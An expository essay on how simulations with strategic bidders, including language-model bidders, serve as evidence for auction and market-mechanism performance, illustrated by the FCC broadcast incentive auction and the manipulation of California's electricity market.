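# Simulated strategic participants as evidence for how a mechanism will perform

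## What a simulated mechanism can be evidence for

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' actions into an outcome and payments. Auctions are the textbook case, but voting procedures and schemes for sharing the cost of a bridge are mechanisms too. The economist Leonid Hurwicz formalized the idea in 1960. In his definition, participants send messages, such as bids in an auction, and a pre-set rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) explains this definition for a general audience.

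Governments now design mechanisms to allocate goods that they used to allocate in other ways. In July 1994, the US Federal Communications Commission sold ten radio-spectrum licences for 617 million dollars in 47 rounds of bidding (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The quest for the perfect auction*, 2020). The economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee invented the auction format for this sale.

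A new mechanism has no track record, but its designers can analyse it with game theory, test it on human subjects in a laboratory, or explore it by computer. Robert Marks takes these three approaches from the economist Alvin Roth in *Analysis and Synthesis*. In a simulation, one program applies the rules and other programs, the simulated participants, act under them. The designer uses the programs' behaviour to infer how the mechanism will perform with real participants.

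### First-price and second-price auctions

In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid that the others cannot see, and the highest bid wins. The winner pays her own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. A strategy is a complete plan for acting under the rules. In these auctions, it specifies what a bidder will bid for each value the object might have to her.

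Suppose a painting is worth 100 to a bidder whose strongest rival bids 80. In a second-price auction, if she bids 100, she wins and pays 80, for a gain of 20. A bid of 90 has the same result. A bid of 75 loses, so she gains nothing. Bidding more than 100 changes her result only if she outbids a rival who also bid more than 100, and then she pays more than the painting is worth to her. Bidding exactly her value therefore does at least as well as any other bid, whatever her rivals do, which makes it a dominant strategy. William Vickrey proved this in 1961, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) sets it out in full.

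A first-price auction has no dominant strategy. A bidder who values the painting at 100 gains nothing by winning it with a bid of 100. The best bid is just above the rival's (81 if the rival bids 80, 61 if the rival bids 60), so the bidder has to guess what the rival will bid. Bidding below one's value to pay less after winning is called bid shading.

When there is no dominant strategy, theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. Suppose two bidders care only about their average gain, and each has a value equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. If one always bids half of his value, his bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 50. The other bidder, with value *v*, then wins with probability *b*/50 if he bids *b*, so his expected gain is (*v* − *b*) × *b*/50. This is largest at *b* = *v*/2, so it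 is an equilibrium for both to bid half of their values.

The seller collects half of the higher value, which averages 33.3. In the second-price auction she collects the lower value, which also averages 33.3. Vickrey showed that the standard auction formats all raise the same revenue on average when bidders are alike and risk-neutral and have independent values, a result economists call revenue equivalence. Some other mechanisms have several equilibria with quite different outcomes.

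### The programs that take the bidders' place

The simplest simulated participant follows a fixed rule, such as bidding its value, bidding nine tenths of it, or choosing at random. Economists call random traders "zero-intelligence" traders and, as Marks describes, use them to study the effects of a market's structure and rules.

A learning algorithm changes its strategy based on its results. *Computing the Perfect Model* (Lehtinen and Kuorikoski, 2007) describes a simulated stock market that LeBaron, Arthur and Palmer built with such traders in 1999. The market has two assets, a bond that pays a constant dividend and a stock that pays a random one. Each trader has a set of forecasting rules, tracks their accuracy, and occasionally drops the worst and recombines the rest into new ones.

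An equilibrium solver skips the learning and calculates where play would have to settle. The program Gambit, for instance, goes through combinations of strategies and checks whether any player could gain by deviating. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski would not call this simulation, because the calculation does not imitate an economic process. For a mechanism test, the difference is smaller than they make it out to be, because a designer who uses computed bids still assumes that real bidders will bid that way.

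The newest kind of simulated participant is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The tester writes a description of the rules and one bidder's situation, and the model's reply contains a bid. The tester doesn't have to write a bidding rule, and the model's behaviour depends on its training and on the wording of the description.

### What the simulation replaces

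According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, an auction's outcome depends on the rules, the object's value to the bidders, and what each bidder knows about that value. All three affect the outcome through the bidders' strategies, so a tester must supply strategies too. The outcome is then *f*(*R*, *S*, *B*, *V*), where *R* is the rules, *S* the strategies open to participants, *B* the way they choose among those strategies, and *V* their values and information. A simulation computes *f*(*R′*, *S′*, *B′*, *V′*), with a stand-in for each input. The designer infers that what is true of the simulated outcome is true of the real one. Any one of the stand-ins can make that inference wrong, even if the other three are accurate.

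Turning an auction's rules into code simplifies them. For example, if the real auction lets a winner withdraw without penalty but the code treats every bid as binding, simulated bidders can't bid very high and decide later whether to go through with the purchase, as real bidders can.

Simulated participants choose their strategies from a set called the strategy menu. If bidders in a first-price auction can choose only between bidding 100, 90 and 80 per cent of their value, they will settle on 80, and the seller will collect 53.3 on average. Regret is the amount a participant could gain by switching to the best available strategy while the others keep theirs. It is zero within this menu, but a bidder who could bid half of her value would raise her expected gain by 56 per cent.

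A simulation replaces the way people choose with a behavioural model, such as truthful bidding or equilibrium play. In the two-bidder first-price auction, truthful bidders would pay the seller 66.7 on average, twice what equilibrium bidders pay. Copying behaviour from past data may not avoid such errors, because a bidder who bids half her value under first-price rules has good reason to stop doing so when the rules change. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique.

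The tester assigns each simulated participant's values and information. Dealers bidding for a raw diamond are all estimating the same resale price, and the winner is likely to be the dealer who overestimated it most. This winner's curse makes bidders cautious. In an English auction, where the price rises, bidders learn from seeing rivals drop out. They learn nothing from rivals in a Dutch auction, where the price falls until somebody accepts it, so they bid lower and the seller earns less. A tester who gave each simulated dealer an independent private value would find no difference in average revenue between the two formats.

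Errors can also cancel, which is worse, because then nothing looks wrong. Suppose a seller has always held first-price auctions with two bidders whose values run up to 100 and who bid half their value. A tester instead assumes that bidders are truthful and their values run only up to 50. The simulated bids have the same distribution as the real ones, so no number of past bids could expose the mistake. But if the seller uses the simulation to estimate what a second-price auction would raise, it gives 16.7 when the right answer is 33.3. Validation, the testing of a model on evidence not used to build it, catches such a mistake only if the rival assumptions would produce different evidence.

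### Explanation, design and experiment

Marks separates simulation that explains a market from simulation that helps to design one. The first kind can be compared with the market's history. One of his examples is branded coffee in a single supermarket. If simulated brand managers who maximise profit set weekly prices much as the real managers did, profit-seeking is a possible explanation of those prices, though other models might fit equally well.

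The designer of a new mechanism has no such history. Marks observes that engineers seldom mind this, since they want a solution that works and do not much care whether it is the only one. That attitude only partly suits mechanism design. A bridge builder chooses the steel, but a mechanism designer chooses only the rules, not the participants, so the mechanism has to work whatever they decide to do. This matters less where the real participants will themselves be programs, as in some online markets that Marks discusses, because the tester may be able to run the same software that will do the trading.

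Philosophers have argued about whether a simulation is closer to a mathematical model or to an experiment. In *Experiments versus models*, Morgan (2005) distinguishes the two by the results they can produce. A model may surprise its builder, but the builder can trace every result back to what went in. An experiment on people can also confound researchers, because the subjects are free to act in ways that no existing theory explains, as when they keep cooperating in games where theory predicts that they will not.

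By that test, an auction with fixed-rule bidders is a model. A learning algorithm may arrive at a bidding pattern that nobody foresaw, but it uses only moves that the code allowed. Language models are harder to classify because nobody wrote down their bidding rule, so in practice a tester can't trace a result back to it. But a result that confounds the tester may be a discovery only about the language model.

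Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, denies that experiments have any general advantage over simulations. The main example is Richard Lenski's laboratory, which has bred twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestral cell since 1988. Researchers have used these populations to draw conclusions about disease-causing bacteria, which closely resemble them, and about sudden changes in the fossil record, which are much further from what the laboratory studies. The strength of either inference is not settled by the fact that the work is an experiment.

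Parke seems to be right about mechanisms. Students in a laboratory and a telecoms company's bidding team are all human, but the company may have hired economists to advise it. *The Philosophy and Epistemology of Simulation* (Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich 2010) summarises Winsberg's view that trust in a simulation rests on trust in the background knowledge used to build it. In a mechanism test, that means knowledge about *R*, *S*, *B* and *V*. Morgan's argument still supports a narrower but important point, that a simulation cannot display an action its code has no way to represent.

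### Five kinds of claim

How good the stand-ins need to be depends on what the designer wants to conclude.

- The level of an outcome: this auction will raise 33 million.
- The direction of an effect: a third bidder will increase revenue.
- A ranking of mechanisms: a first-price auction will raise more than a second-price one, by some unstated amount.
- The existence of a failure. An important case is an exploit, a strategy that profits a participant by defeating the purpose of the rules, whether or not it breaks them.
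- The absence of failures: no such strategy exists.

The running example shows how the claims about level, direction and ranking differ. The table gives the seller's average revenue when values are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

| Behavioural model | First-price, two bidders | Second-price, two bidders | First-price, three bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 66.7 | 33.3 | 75 |
| Equilibrium | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50 |

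Suppose that real bidders play the equilibrium and the tester assumes truthful bidding. The predicted revenue level for the two-bidder first-price auction is then double the real one. The ranking is also wrong, because the simulation puts the first-price auction far ahead of a format that actually raises the same revenue. But the simulation correctly predicts the direction of the change from adding a third bidder, which increases revenue in both rows.

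A simulation can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Ranking two mechanisms means predicting the direction of the effect of changing the rules, and bidders adapt to the rules. Rankings also depend on bidders' values. Vickrey found that when bidders differ in the values they are likely to have, the first-price auction earns more for some distributions of values and the second-price auction earns more for others.

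Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich are pessimistic about predicting levels. They judge that most agent-based simulations, which build up an outcome from many interacting participants, cannot make point predictions and at best offer possible scenarios. A policy maker can still use these scenarios by choosing the option whose worst case is least bad, or one that does tolerably well across the range. Both methods are sensitive to how many far-fetched scenarios the modeller includes.

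### Finding a failure and not finding one

One example is enough to show that a failure exists. Showing that none exists takes an argument about every case.

*Asymmetric information and economic institutions* uses the example of Erika selling a piano to Peter. Each names a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. If a tester's simulated traders always name their true values, the piano will change hands exactly when Peter values it more. If the piano is worth 200 to Erika and 600 to Peter, honest prices lead to a sale at 400. But if Erika names 400 instead, the piano sells for 500 and she is 100 better off. Had it been worth only 300 to Peter, naming 400 would have prevented a sale that could have benefited both. When their values are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000, even in the best equilibrium they trade only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least 250, so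 7 in 16 of the worthwhile sales never happen.

A single simulated seller who overstates her value is enough to expose the flaw. Richiardi (2004), in *The promises and perils of Agent-Based Computational Economics*, makes the general point that one simulation may be enough to show that an institution does not work as intended. Anyone who doubts the result can apply the rules to the recorded prices again. The run proves that the modelled rules are flawed, given what the other side did. The deployed mechanism has the same flaw if the code matches the real rules, which a designer can often check directly. The run is not evidence of how often real sellers would exploit the flaw.

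Marks treats a model as a conjunction of many assumptions and argues that if running it produces some behaviour, those assumptions together are sufficient for it. If the behaviour does not appear, it follows only that this combination of assumptions did not produce it, and changing one might. If a test reveals no exploit, that therefore means only that none appeared under the rules, menu, behavioural model and values used.

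Marks allows an exception where the space of possibilities is small enough to search completely. In a second-price auction with two bidders whose values and bids are whole numbers from 0 to 10, there are 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 combinations of a bidder's value, her bid and her rival's bid. A program can check every combination and so prove that bidding her true value always does at least as well as any other bid, though the proof covers only these whole-number values and bids.

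Realistic auctions soon have too many strategies to test them all. With ten rounds and 20 possible bids in each, one bidder already has about ten trillion possible sequences of bids, and there are far more strategies if each bid can depend on what rivals did earlier. Testers therefore try a random sample. A thousand runs without a failure are some evidence that failures are rare in such samples, because if 0.3 per cent or more of the draws led to a failure, all thousand runs would be clean less than one time in twenty. But this limits only how often randomly drawn strategies lead to a failure, while a bidder with money at stake chooses her strategy deliberately and needs to find only one that is profitable.

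## Strategies left out of the simulated menu

A tester cannot try every strategy, so someone has to choose which ones to include, and even a sensible-looking list can omit the one that matters. In auction simulations, a convenient choice is a short list of shading factors, so that a bidder may bid, say, 30, 50 or 70 per cent of her value. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) uses such lists as its running example. The method it describes simulates combinations of strategies, records what each participant earns, and looks for an equilibrium in the resulting table of payoffs.

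### A bidder who wants two units

A seller has two identical units. The two highest bids win, and winners pay the highest losing bid for each unit they win. Bidder A values each unit at 10 and so submits two bids. Bidder B wants only one unit, which he values at 8.

If both bid truthfully, A bids 10 and 10 and B bids 8. A wins both units at a price of 8 each. Her surplus (value minus payment) is 20 − 16 = 4, and the seller's revenue is 16.

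Suppose the tester lets A scale both bids by a common factor between 0.7 and 1. Any factor above 0.8 leaves the result unchanged. Below 0.8, B outbids A for one unit, and A's own second bid becomes the highest losing bid, which sets the price. With a factor of 0.7, A wins one unit at 7 and her surplus is 3. No factor in the range beats truthful bidding, so the tester predicts that A will bid truthfully and the seller will collect 16.

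A real bidder in A's position could also bid 10 for the first unit and 0 for the second. A and B then win one unit each, and because the highest losing bid is 0, the price and revenue are both 0. A's surplus is 10. B cannot improve on a free unit and A cannot improve on 10, so this is an equilibrium. It is inefficient, because the second unit goes to B, who values it at 8, instead of A, who values it at 10. Economists call A's strategy demand reduction, which means that a buyer asks for less than she wants to lower the price of what she gets. Sellers can do the reverse and hold back supply to raise the price.

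A menu with only two strategies, "truthful" and "drop the second bid", would have revealed the problem, while a thousand factors between 0.7 and 1 would not. A wider range of factors would at least have given a warning, since a factor of 0.5 earns A a surplus of 5.

### Regret inside and outside the menu

Let *S* be the set of all strategies that the rules allow a bidder and *X* the part of it on the menu. The full game allows everything in *S*, and the restricted game only what is in *X*. Write *u*(*s*) for what the bidder earns from strategy *s* while the others keep theirs, and *s*\* for the strategy she now plays. Then:

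- restricted-game regret = (the largest *u*(*s*) for *s* in *X*) − *u*(*s*\*)
- full-game regret = (the largest *u*(*s*) for *s* in *S*) − *u*(*s*\*)

When A bids truthfully, her restricted-game regret is 4 − 4 = 0 and her full-game regret is 10 − 4 = 6.

Everything in *X* is also in *S*, so restricted-game regret is a lower bound on full-game regret, as Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021) point out in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*. But even a restricted-game regret of zero doesn't limit how profitable the missing strategies could be. If the rules contained another loophole worth 1,000 to A, her full-game regret would be 996, and her restricted-game regret would still be zero.

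The outcome that looks most stable on the menu can be the least stable in the full game. Wang and colleagues constructed a two-player game with three strategies and then removed the third. Only one of the four remaining combinations of single strategies has zero regret within the reduced menu. With the third strategy restored, that combination has a total regret of 10 across both players, compared with 4, 7 and 7 for the others.

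A longer menu also doesn't always bring the tester closer to the truth. Wellman and colleagues discuss a four-strategy game in which a tester adds one strategy at a time and solves the restricted game after each addition. The solution's full-game regret rises from 3 to 4 to 5, then falls to zero only when the fourth strategy is added. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with a much larger menu. They used three methods to generate strategies for Leduc poker, a simplified card game small enough for a computer to calculate the best possible reply exactly. The combined pool had 1,350 strategies for each player. One method's strategies had low regret when measured against the pool, but higher regret than the other methods' strategies when measured against the best possible replies.

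More simulation runs do not solve the problem either, because they reduce only the random error in the estimated payoffs of strategies on the menu. If every estimated payoff is within 0.01 of its true value, a bidder at the computed equilibrium can gain at most 0.02 by switching to another strategy on the menu. But in the two-unit auction, A could still gain 6 by switching to a strategy that is not on the menu.

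### The broadcast incentive auction

The same omission occurred in the analysis of a real auction. In March 2016 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began buying spectrum from television stations to resell to wireless carriers. It first ran a reverse auction, in which stations bid to give up their licences, and then a forward auction, in which carriers bid for the cleared spectrum. Stations that stayed on the air had to fit into the remaining channels without interfering with one another. If the carriers' bids did not cover the cost, the FCC lowered the amount of spectrum it aimed to clear and ran both auctions again. At the initial target of 126 megahertz (MHz), stations demanded 86.4 billion dollars and carriers offered 23.1 billion. The auction closed a year later at 84 MHz. Carriers paid 19.6 billion dollars, and stations received 10.1 billion.

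The reverse auction used a descending clock. The FCC gave each station a weight called its "broadcast volume", which increased with the population it served and the number of stations it could interfere with. The station's price was this weight times a base price that started at 900 and fell each round. At each new price, a station could stay in the auction, or withdraw and keep broadcasting. Each station that withdrew took up channel space. Once the FCC's software could no longer guarantee a channel for a station still in the auction, that station "froze", meaning its price stopped falling and it sold its licence at that price.

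An owner with one station should stay in the auction until the price falls to what the station is worth to her, and then leave. She may miss a profitable sale if she leaves earlier, or sell at a loss if she stays longer. *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (Milgrom and Segal, 2020) shows that this strategy is dominant in a stronger sense than usual, because the owner needs to know only that her price will never rise and that she can leave whenever it falls. She does not have to understand how the FCC sets prices, or even trust it to follow its own rules.

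### Why owners of several stations can gain by withholding one

The argument fails for an owner of two stations, because withdrawing one can raise the price of the other. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example of three stations. Each has a weight of 1, and only one channel is left, so the FCC must buy two of the three.

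| Station | Owner | Value to owner | Result if all are truthful | Result if firm 1 withholds station 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firm 1 | 100 | sells at 500 | sells at 900 |
| 2 | Firm 2 | 500 | stays on air | sells at 900 |
| 3 | Firm 1 | 300 | sells at 500 | stays on air |

With truthful bidding, station 2 withdraws when the price reaches 500 and takes the channel. Stations 1 and 3 freeze at that price, and firm 1's profit is 400 + 200 = 600. If firm 1 instead withdraws station 3 at the opening price of 900, the other two freeze immediately and firm 1 makes 800 on station 1. The FCC still buys two stations, but it pays 1,800 instead of 1,000, and viewers lose a station worth 500 instead of one worth 300.

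Withholding a station is profitable when the extra money the firm gets for the station it sells exceeds the profit it gives up on the one it withholds. Here the extra money is 400 and the lost profit is 200. The best station to withhold therefore has a low weight and a high value to its owner, while the best one to sell has a high weight and a low value.

Milgrom and Segal, who were on the team that advised the FCC, knew that sellers of several units have a reason to reduce supply. Yet when they compared the FCC's design with a Vickrey auction, they simulated 202 stations in and around New York as if each had a separate owner who bid truthfully. On that assumption, the stations the FCC's design bought were worth on average 5 per cent more than the least valuable set that would have cleared the spectrum. Because the simulation included only truthful bidding, it cannot show what it would cost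 if owners of several stations withheld some of them.

They argue in their defence that the auction's main challenge was to attract hundreds of small broadcasters, most of whom would sell at most one station in any market and would not hire expensive advisers. They add that market power became a bigger concern after the design was largely complete, when investors bought several stations in the same markets. Three private equity firms bought 48 stations between 2011 and 2015, but Doraszelski and colleagues calculate that these were only 4 per cent of the stations in chains, and that the great majority of joint ownership was long-standing. In 124 of the 202 local markets they studied, at least one owner held two or more stations.

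### Adding one strategy to the menu

To estimate what withholding could cost, Doraszelski and colleagues first valued 1,670 stations in UHF, the band the FCC wanted to clear. They valued each commercial station at the higher of two figures: its cash flow times a multiple estimated from past station sales, or the value of its licence and tower alone, based on the population it could reach. For non-commercial stations they used only the second figure. Because individual stations' cash flows are confidential, the researchers inferred them from advertising revenue and industry averages, and drew 100 sets of values to allow for the uncertainty.

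They then simulated the auction with a menu of two bids. Owners with several stations in a market could bid truthfully on a station or withhold it at the opening price, and everyone else bid truthfully. Leaving out other bids matters less than it might seem, because they prove that whenever an owner gains by bidding above a station's value, withholding it is at least as profitable. By a similar argument, an owner who gains by bidding below value does at least as well by bidding zero. They left zero bids off the menu after checking that including them made little difference to payouts in New York.

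Each set of values had 52,356 combinations of bids to test. The 84 MHz target alone took 23,710 days of processor time. To keep the task feasible, the study divided the country into regional problems and allowed strategic bidding in only one market at a time.

| Clearing target | Simulated payout, truthful | Simulated payout, strategic | Increase | Increase with proposed restriction | Actual auction |
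|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 MHz | $15.8bn | $22.5bn | 42.4% | 4.6% | $86.4bn demanded |
| 84 MHz | $2.5bn | $2.8bn | 13.5% | 3.9% | $10.1bn paid |

The effect is smaller at the lower target because the FCC needs fewer stations, and the ones that set the price are close in value. If one drops out, the next costs only slightly more.

In one simulated equilibrium for Philadelphia at the 126 MHz target, the private equity firm NRJ withholds a small station worth about $230,000. It gives up $40.6 million in profit on that station but gains $51.8 million on its other one. Total payouts in the market rise from $1.0 billion to $1.5 billion, and much of the increase goes to owners who did not withhold a station. Nationally, owners with one station in a market gain almost as much in percentage terms as owners with several.

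Doraszelski and colleagues also tested a rule that would require an owner that withholds a station to withhold all of its stations with a higher broadcast volume too. The owner could then no longer withhold a minor station to raise the price of a major one. In the simulation, the rule removes 89 per cent of the payout increase at 126 MHz and 71 per cent at 84 MHz. In *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction*, a summary for general readers published by Microeconomic Insights, the same economists concede that the rule might not survive a legal challenge. The estimates also depend on the same short menu of strategies. A chain that could no longer withhold a small station in Philadelphia might respond by withholding one in a neighbouring market, which the simulation did not allow.

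### The gap between simulated and actual payouts

The simulated payout at 84 MHz is $2.8 billion, just over a quarter of what the FCC actually paid. Doraszelski and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to two assumptions.

The simulation assumes that all 1,670 eligible stations take part, but only 898 did. When the economists reran it with the actual participants, the payout rose to 4.76 billion, and the increase due to strategic bidding fell slightly, to 9.8 per cent over truthful bidding. The rerun takes non-participation as given, although staying out is also a way to withhold a station. Stations in chains took part less often than independent ones (40 against 54 per cent), as one would expect if some chains were withholding stations this way, though chains may have had other reasons to stay out.

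The other assumption is that owners bid strategically within only one market. The economists relaxed it in a single case, by letting NRJ coordinate a station in Harrisburg with its two in Philadelphia. Payouts in Philadelphia rose by a further 6.3 per cent. Doing the same for every chain would have required more computation than the economists could manage.

The estimated values were probably also wrong. After the auction, the FCC published the prices at which stations had withdrawn. Owners with only one station nationwide should have withdrawn at their true value, so their exit prices can be used to check the estimates. For stations valued by cash flow, the exit price rose by about $1.14 for each dollar of estimated value, which is statistically indistinguishable from one for one. For stations valued by licence and tower, it rose by about $8.26. The simulation therefore seems to have undervalued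 many stations in the second group, and changing the menu of strategies would not correct that.

The evidence that real owners withheld stations is suggestive at best. The private equity firms sold 19 of their 48 stations in the auction and another 26 soon afterwards, mostly at a loss. The economists consider this hard to reconcile with a simple plan to resell at a profit. But in their simulation, these firms sell 18.7 stations on average if all owners are truthful and 18.5 if owners are strategic, so the actual number sold fits both cases about equally well. The argument that withholding was profitable rests on the rules and the ownership records, and it is much stronger than the support for any particular dollar figure.

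### When a small menu is good enough

The main argument for small menus is that larger ones require many more simulations. With *n* interchangeable bidders and *k* strategies, a tester has to simulate (*n* + *k* − 1)! / (*n*! (*k* − 1)!) combinations. For ten bidders, that is 66 with three strategies and about 20 million with twenty. Wellman and colleagues accept that fixing the menu in advance limits what the analysis can show, and much of their survey concerns algorithms that enlarge the menu.

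Another argument is that real bidders use few strategies, so a short menu may already contain the ones that matter. Wellman and colleagues consider a restricted game directly relevant when its strategies are representative of real behaviour. Data from the incentive auction offer some support for the argument. Of the 482 owners in the data, 302 had a single station. Among the single-station owners whose stations had a cash-flow valuation, exit prices are on average consistent with truthful bidding.

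But a menu that describes most bidders correctly can still give the wrong revenue if the few it misdescribes set the price. In the simulations, 498 stations shared an owner with another station in the same market. Withholding about 29 of them was enough to produce the 13.5 per cent increase, and withholding about 39 was enough to produce the 42.4 per cent increase. A designer who relies on bidders using simple strategies therefore needs evidence especially about the largest and best-advised bidders.

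A proof that the omitted strategies would gain participants nothing justifies leaving them out better than evidence about typical behaviour does. Doraszelski and colleagues could replace a continuous range of bids with a single option, withholding, because it is provably at least as good as any milder overbid. Without such a proof, even a natural restriction can exclude the best strategy. In a combinatorial auction, bidders can bid on packages of goods, and most earlier research assumed that they bid only on packages they want. *The Cost of Simple Bidding in Combinatorial Auctions* (Bosshard and Seuken, 2020) identifies a class of cases in which such bids are never optimal in equilibrium under either of the two most widely used payment rules. There, a bidder does strictly better by also bidding on goods she doesn't want. In the worst case, someone who wants a single good may have to bid on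 a number of packages that grows exponentially with the size of the auction.

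## Exploits that lie outside the modelled game

If an exploit's profit comes from something a simulation leaves out, the simulation can miss the exploit even when its menu contains every strategy the rules allow. The model boundary separates the actions, payoffs and linked markets that a simulation represents from those it does not.

Suppose a bidder values a painting at 100 and her rival bids 120 in a second-price auction with whole-number bids. Any bid below 120 loses and gains her nothing in the auction. But she has also agreed to sell a similar painting of her own next week for whatever this one fetches. Her losing bid sets the price, so bidding 119 instead of 100 raises the price of both paintings by 19, and she receives the extra 19 for hers. A simulation of the auction alone will record a gain of zero for every losing bid, including 119. Attackers on blockchain markets have profited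 similarly, by moving a price that a second market relied on.

The regret formulas compare values of *u*(*s*), the bidder's payoff from strategy *s* inside the modelled game. Let *w*(*s*) be the bidder's payoff from the same strategy elsewhere, so that the real payoff is *u*(*s*) + *w*(*s*). Truthful bidding has zero regret under *u*, even in the full game, but its regret under *u* + *w* is 19. In the broadcast incentive auction, by contrast, the whole profit from withholding a station came through the auction's own payments, so a longer menu of strategies was enough to reveal it.

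Sometimes a simulation misses an exploit because its participants can't take the necessary action. For example, a bidder might value a painting at 100 and have only one rival, who would bid 80. She could pay the rival 30 to stay away. She would then gain 70 instead of 20, the rival would gain 30 instead of nothing, and the seller's revenue would fall from 80 to zero.

A false identity can do similar damage. Suppose Ben values a pair of licences at 100 and Ann values the pair at 80, and neither has any use for one licence alone. Each winner pays the amount by which her presence reduces the value the other bidders get, a rule that makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy. If both bid truthfully, Ben wins and pays 80. But if Ann registers as two people, each bidding 80 for one licence, their bids total 160 and she wins both licences. If one identity were absent, Ben would win and get a value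 of 100. With both present, the other identity gets a licence apparently worth 80, so each identity pays the difference of 20, and Ann pays 40 in total for a pair she values at 80. A simulation with a fixed list of participants cannot include this strategy, however finely it divides their bids.

### Two rulebooks and a 30-megawatt line

California opened a wholesale electricity market on 1 April 1998 and divided the work between two organisations. The California Power Exchange (PX) auctioned energy for each hour of the following day. The California Independent System Operator (ISO) ran most of the transmission grid, decided who could use crowded lines, and balanced supply and demand in real time. The state's three large utilities had to buy and sell all their power through the PX.

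The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets in the United States, later investigated them. FERC's *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003) describes the daily sequence. The PX held its 24 hourly auctions at 7 a.m. and sent the resulting schedules to the ISO at 10. If a line was overloaded, the ISO changed the schedules and calculated a congestion charge at 1 p.m. The PX then used that charge to set separate prices for each zone of the state. The price a seller received therefore depended on a charge that a different organisation calculated after the PX auction.

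Perot Systems, a technology company, helped integrate and test the ISO's software. It also tried to sell energy companies advice on how to trade in the new market. Its *California Market Structure*, a set of slides the company disclosed in a 2002 filing, disputes the "folk wisdom" that sellers earn most by bidding their true costs. That belief assumes each seller is small and the market runs only once or infrequently. The slides recommend having experts study the rules and the competitors, testing strategies on a detailed computer model, and then having red and blue teams compete on that model.

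One example in the slides uses Silverpeak, a line with a capacity of only 30 megawatts (MW):

1. A trader offers 250 megawatt-hours (MWh) in the PX auction at a price of zero and wins. The PX price is $25.
2. He schedules 200 MWh in southern California and 50 MWh over Silverpeak, which overloads the line.
3. The ISO normally rations a crowded line using "adjustment bids", the prices at which sellers will change their output. The trader submits none for his 50 MWh. The ISO therefore cuts his schedule on the line to 30 MWh and imposes a default charge of $250 per MWh.
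4. The PX must now set zone prices that differ by exactly $250. Its rules forbid negative prices, and the southern California price must cover the most expensive energy bought there, which costs $30. The lowest prices that satisfy all these conditions are zero at Silverpeak and $250 in southern California.

The trader gets $220 more for each of his 200 MWh, or $44,000 for the hour. In exchange, he gives away 30 MWh at Silverpeak, which would have earned about $750 at the original price. At that cost, anyone with more than 3.4 MWh to sell in southern California would profit from overloading the line.

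Each organisation's rule looks reasonable on its own. A high default charge discourages people from overloading a line, and a ban on negative prices spares sellers from paying someone to take their power. A tester has to model both sets of rules together to see the profit from overloading Silverpeak. A simulation of the PX auction with a fixed congestion charge would show no gain from it, and a simulation of the ISO's line allocation without energy sales would show only a trader running up a charge.

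To close this gap, the PX allowed negative prices, and the ISO began to base its default charge on the adjustment bids it had received and used. Even with a charge of $250, the southern California price could then stay at $30 while the Silverpeak price fell to minus $220. The trader would pay $6,600 an hour to have his 30 MWh taken away and gain nothing on the other 200.

The corrections had changed how an overload affected prices, but traders could still overload the line on purpose. According to the journalists Bethany McLean and Peter Elkind in *The Smartest Guys in the Room* (2003), the energy company Enron scheduled 2,900 MW in May 1999 on the Silverpeak line, which could carry only 15 MW.

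### Exploits in the working market

*California's Electricity Market* (2003) is the transcript of a House Committee on Government Reform hearing at which several people involved in the market's launch testified. Terry Winter, the ISO's president, said that testers had found 1,045 software discrepancies that needed correction. Paul Gribik, who worked on the market for Perot Systems, said that the tests checked that the computer systems could communicate and returned the expected numbers, but that nobody simulated how the market would operate or had teams of people play the participants.

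Little seemed wrong with California's electricity market in 1998 and 1999, when the average wholesale price, including reserve services, was below $33 per MWh in both years. By December 2000 it was $264.50. Kleit (2017), in *Market Manipulation in California’s Electricity Markets*, describes how companies exploited the rules during the crisis.

In the scheme that Enron's traders called "Death Star", a company collected money for relieving congestion without moving any electricity. The ISO paid for power scheduled against the main flow on a congested line, because such power frees up capacity. A trader would schedule power in that direction through California, then schedule its return over lines outside the state. The schedules formed a closed loop, so no plant had to generate anything. The ISO could see only the part of the loop inside California. In a simulation limited to that part, the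 schedule would appear useful, whatever Californian bids the simulation allowed.

Price caps created another opportunity. The ISO capped prices in its own market at $250 in June 1998, after they suddenly rose above $9,000, and imposed caps again in 2000. But when power ran short, it would pay more than the cap for electricity from other states. Sellers could therefore send Californian power across the border and sell it back as an import, a practice known as megawatt laundering. No test of the original rules could have revealed this exploit, because the cap did not yet exist. A tester would have had to rerun the analysis with the cap and the neighbouring states included.

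Buyers also exploited the gap between the two markets. Utilities were supposed to buy the power they needed from the PX, but Kleit reports that the ISO had no penalty for false demand forecasts. On 26 December 2000, the utility Pacific Gas and Electric needed 11,641 MWh for the hour at 4 p.m. and bought only 8,000 in advance. If the smaller order lowered the PX price by $10 per MWh, the utility saved $80,000 on what it bought there. It came out ahead if each of the remaining 3,641 MWh cost less than about $22 more in the real-time market than it would have in the PX. A model of the PX alone would have to treat that remainder as demand the utility did not have, or as customers left without power.

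The economist Charles Cicchetti told the House Committee on Government Reform that the ISO's real-time market was meant to supply about 2 or 3 per cent of the state's energy. By late 2000 it was supplying 35 per cent.

It is much harder to say how far these exploits raised prices. FERC found clear evidence of manipulation, but said it worked largely because supply was short, the market design was flawed and the rules were inconsistent. Winter thought that sellers' power to charge excessive prices had done more harm than trading games. Kleit, who once worked for Enron as an outside expert, emphasises drought, scarce pollution permits and expensive gas. In his illustration, a fourfold increase in the gas price raises the electricity price from $50 to $140 without any manipulation.

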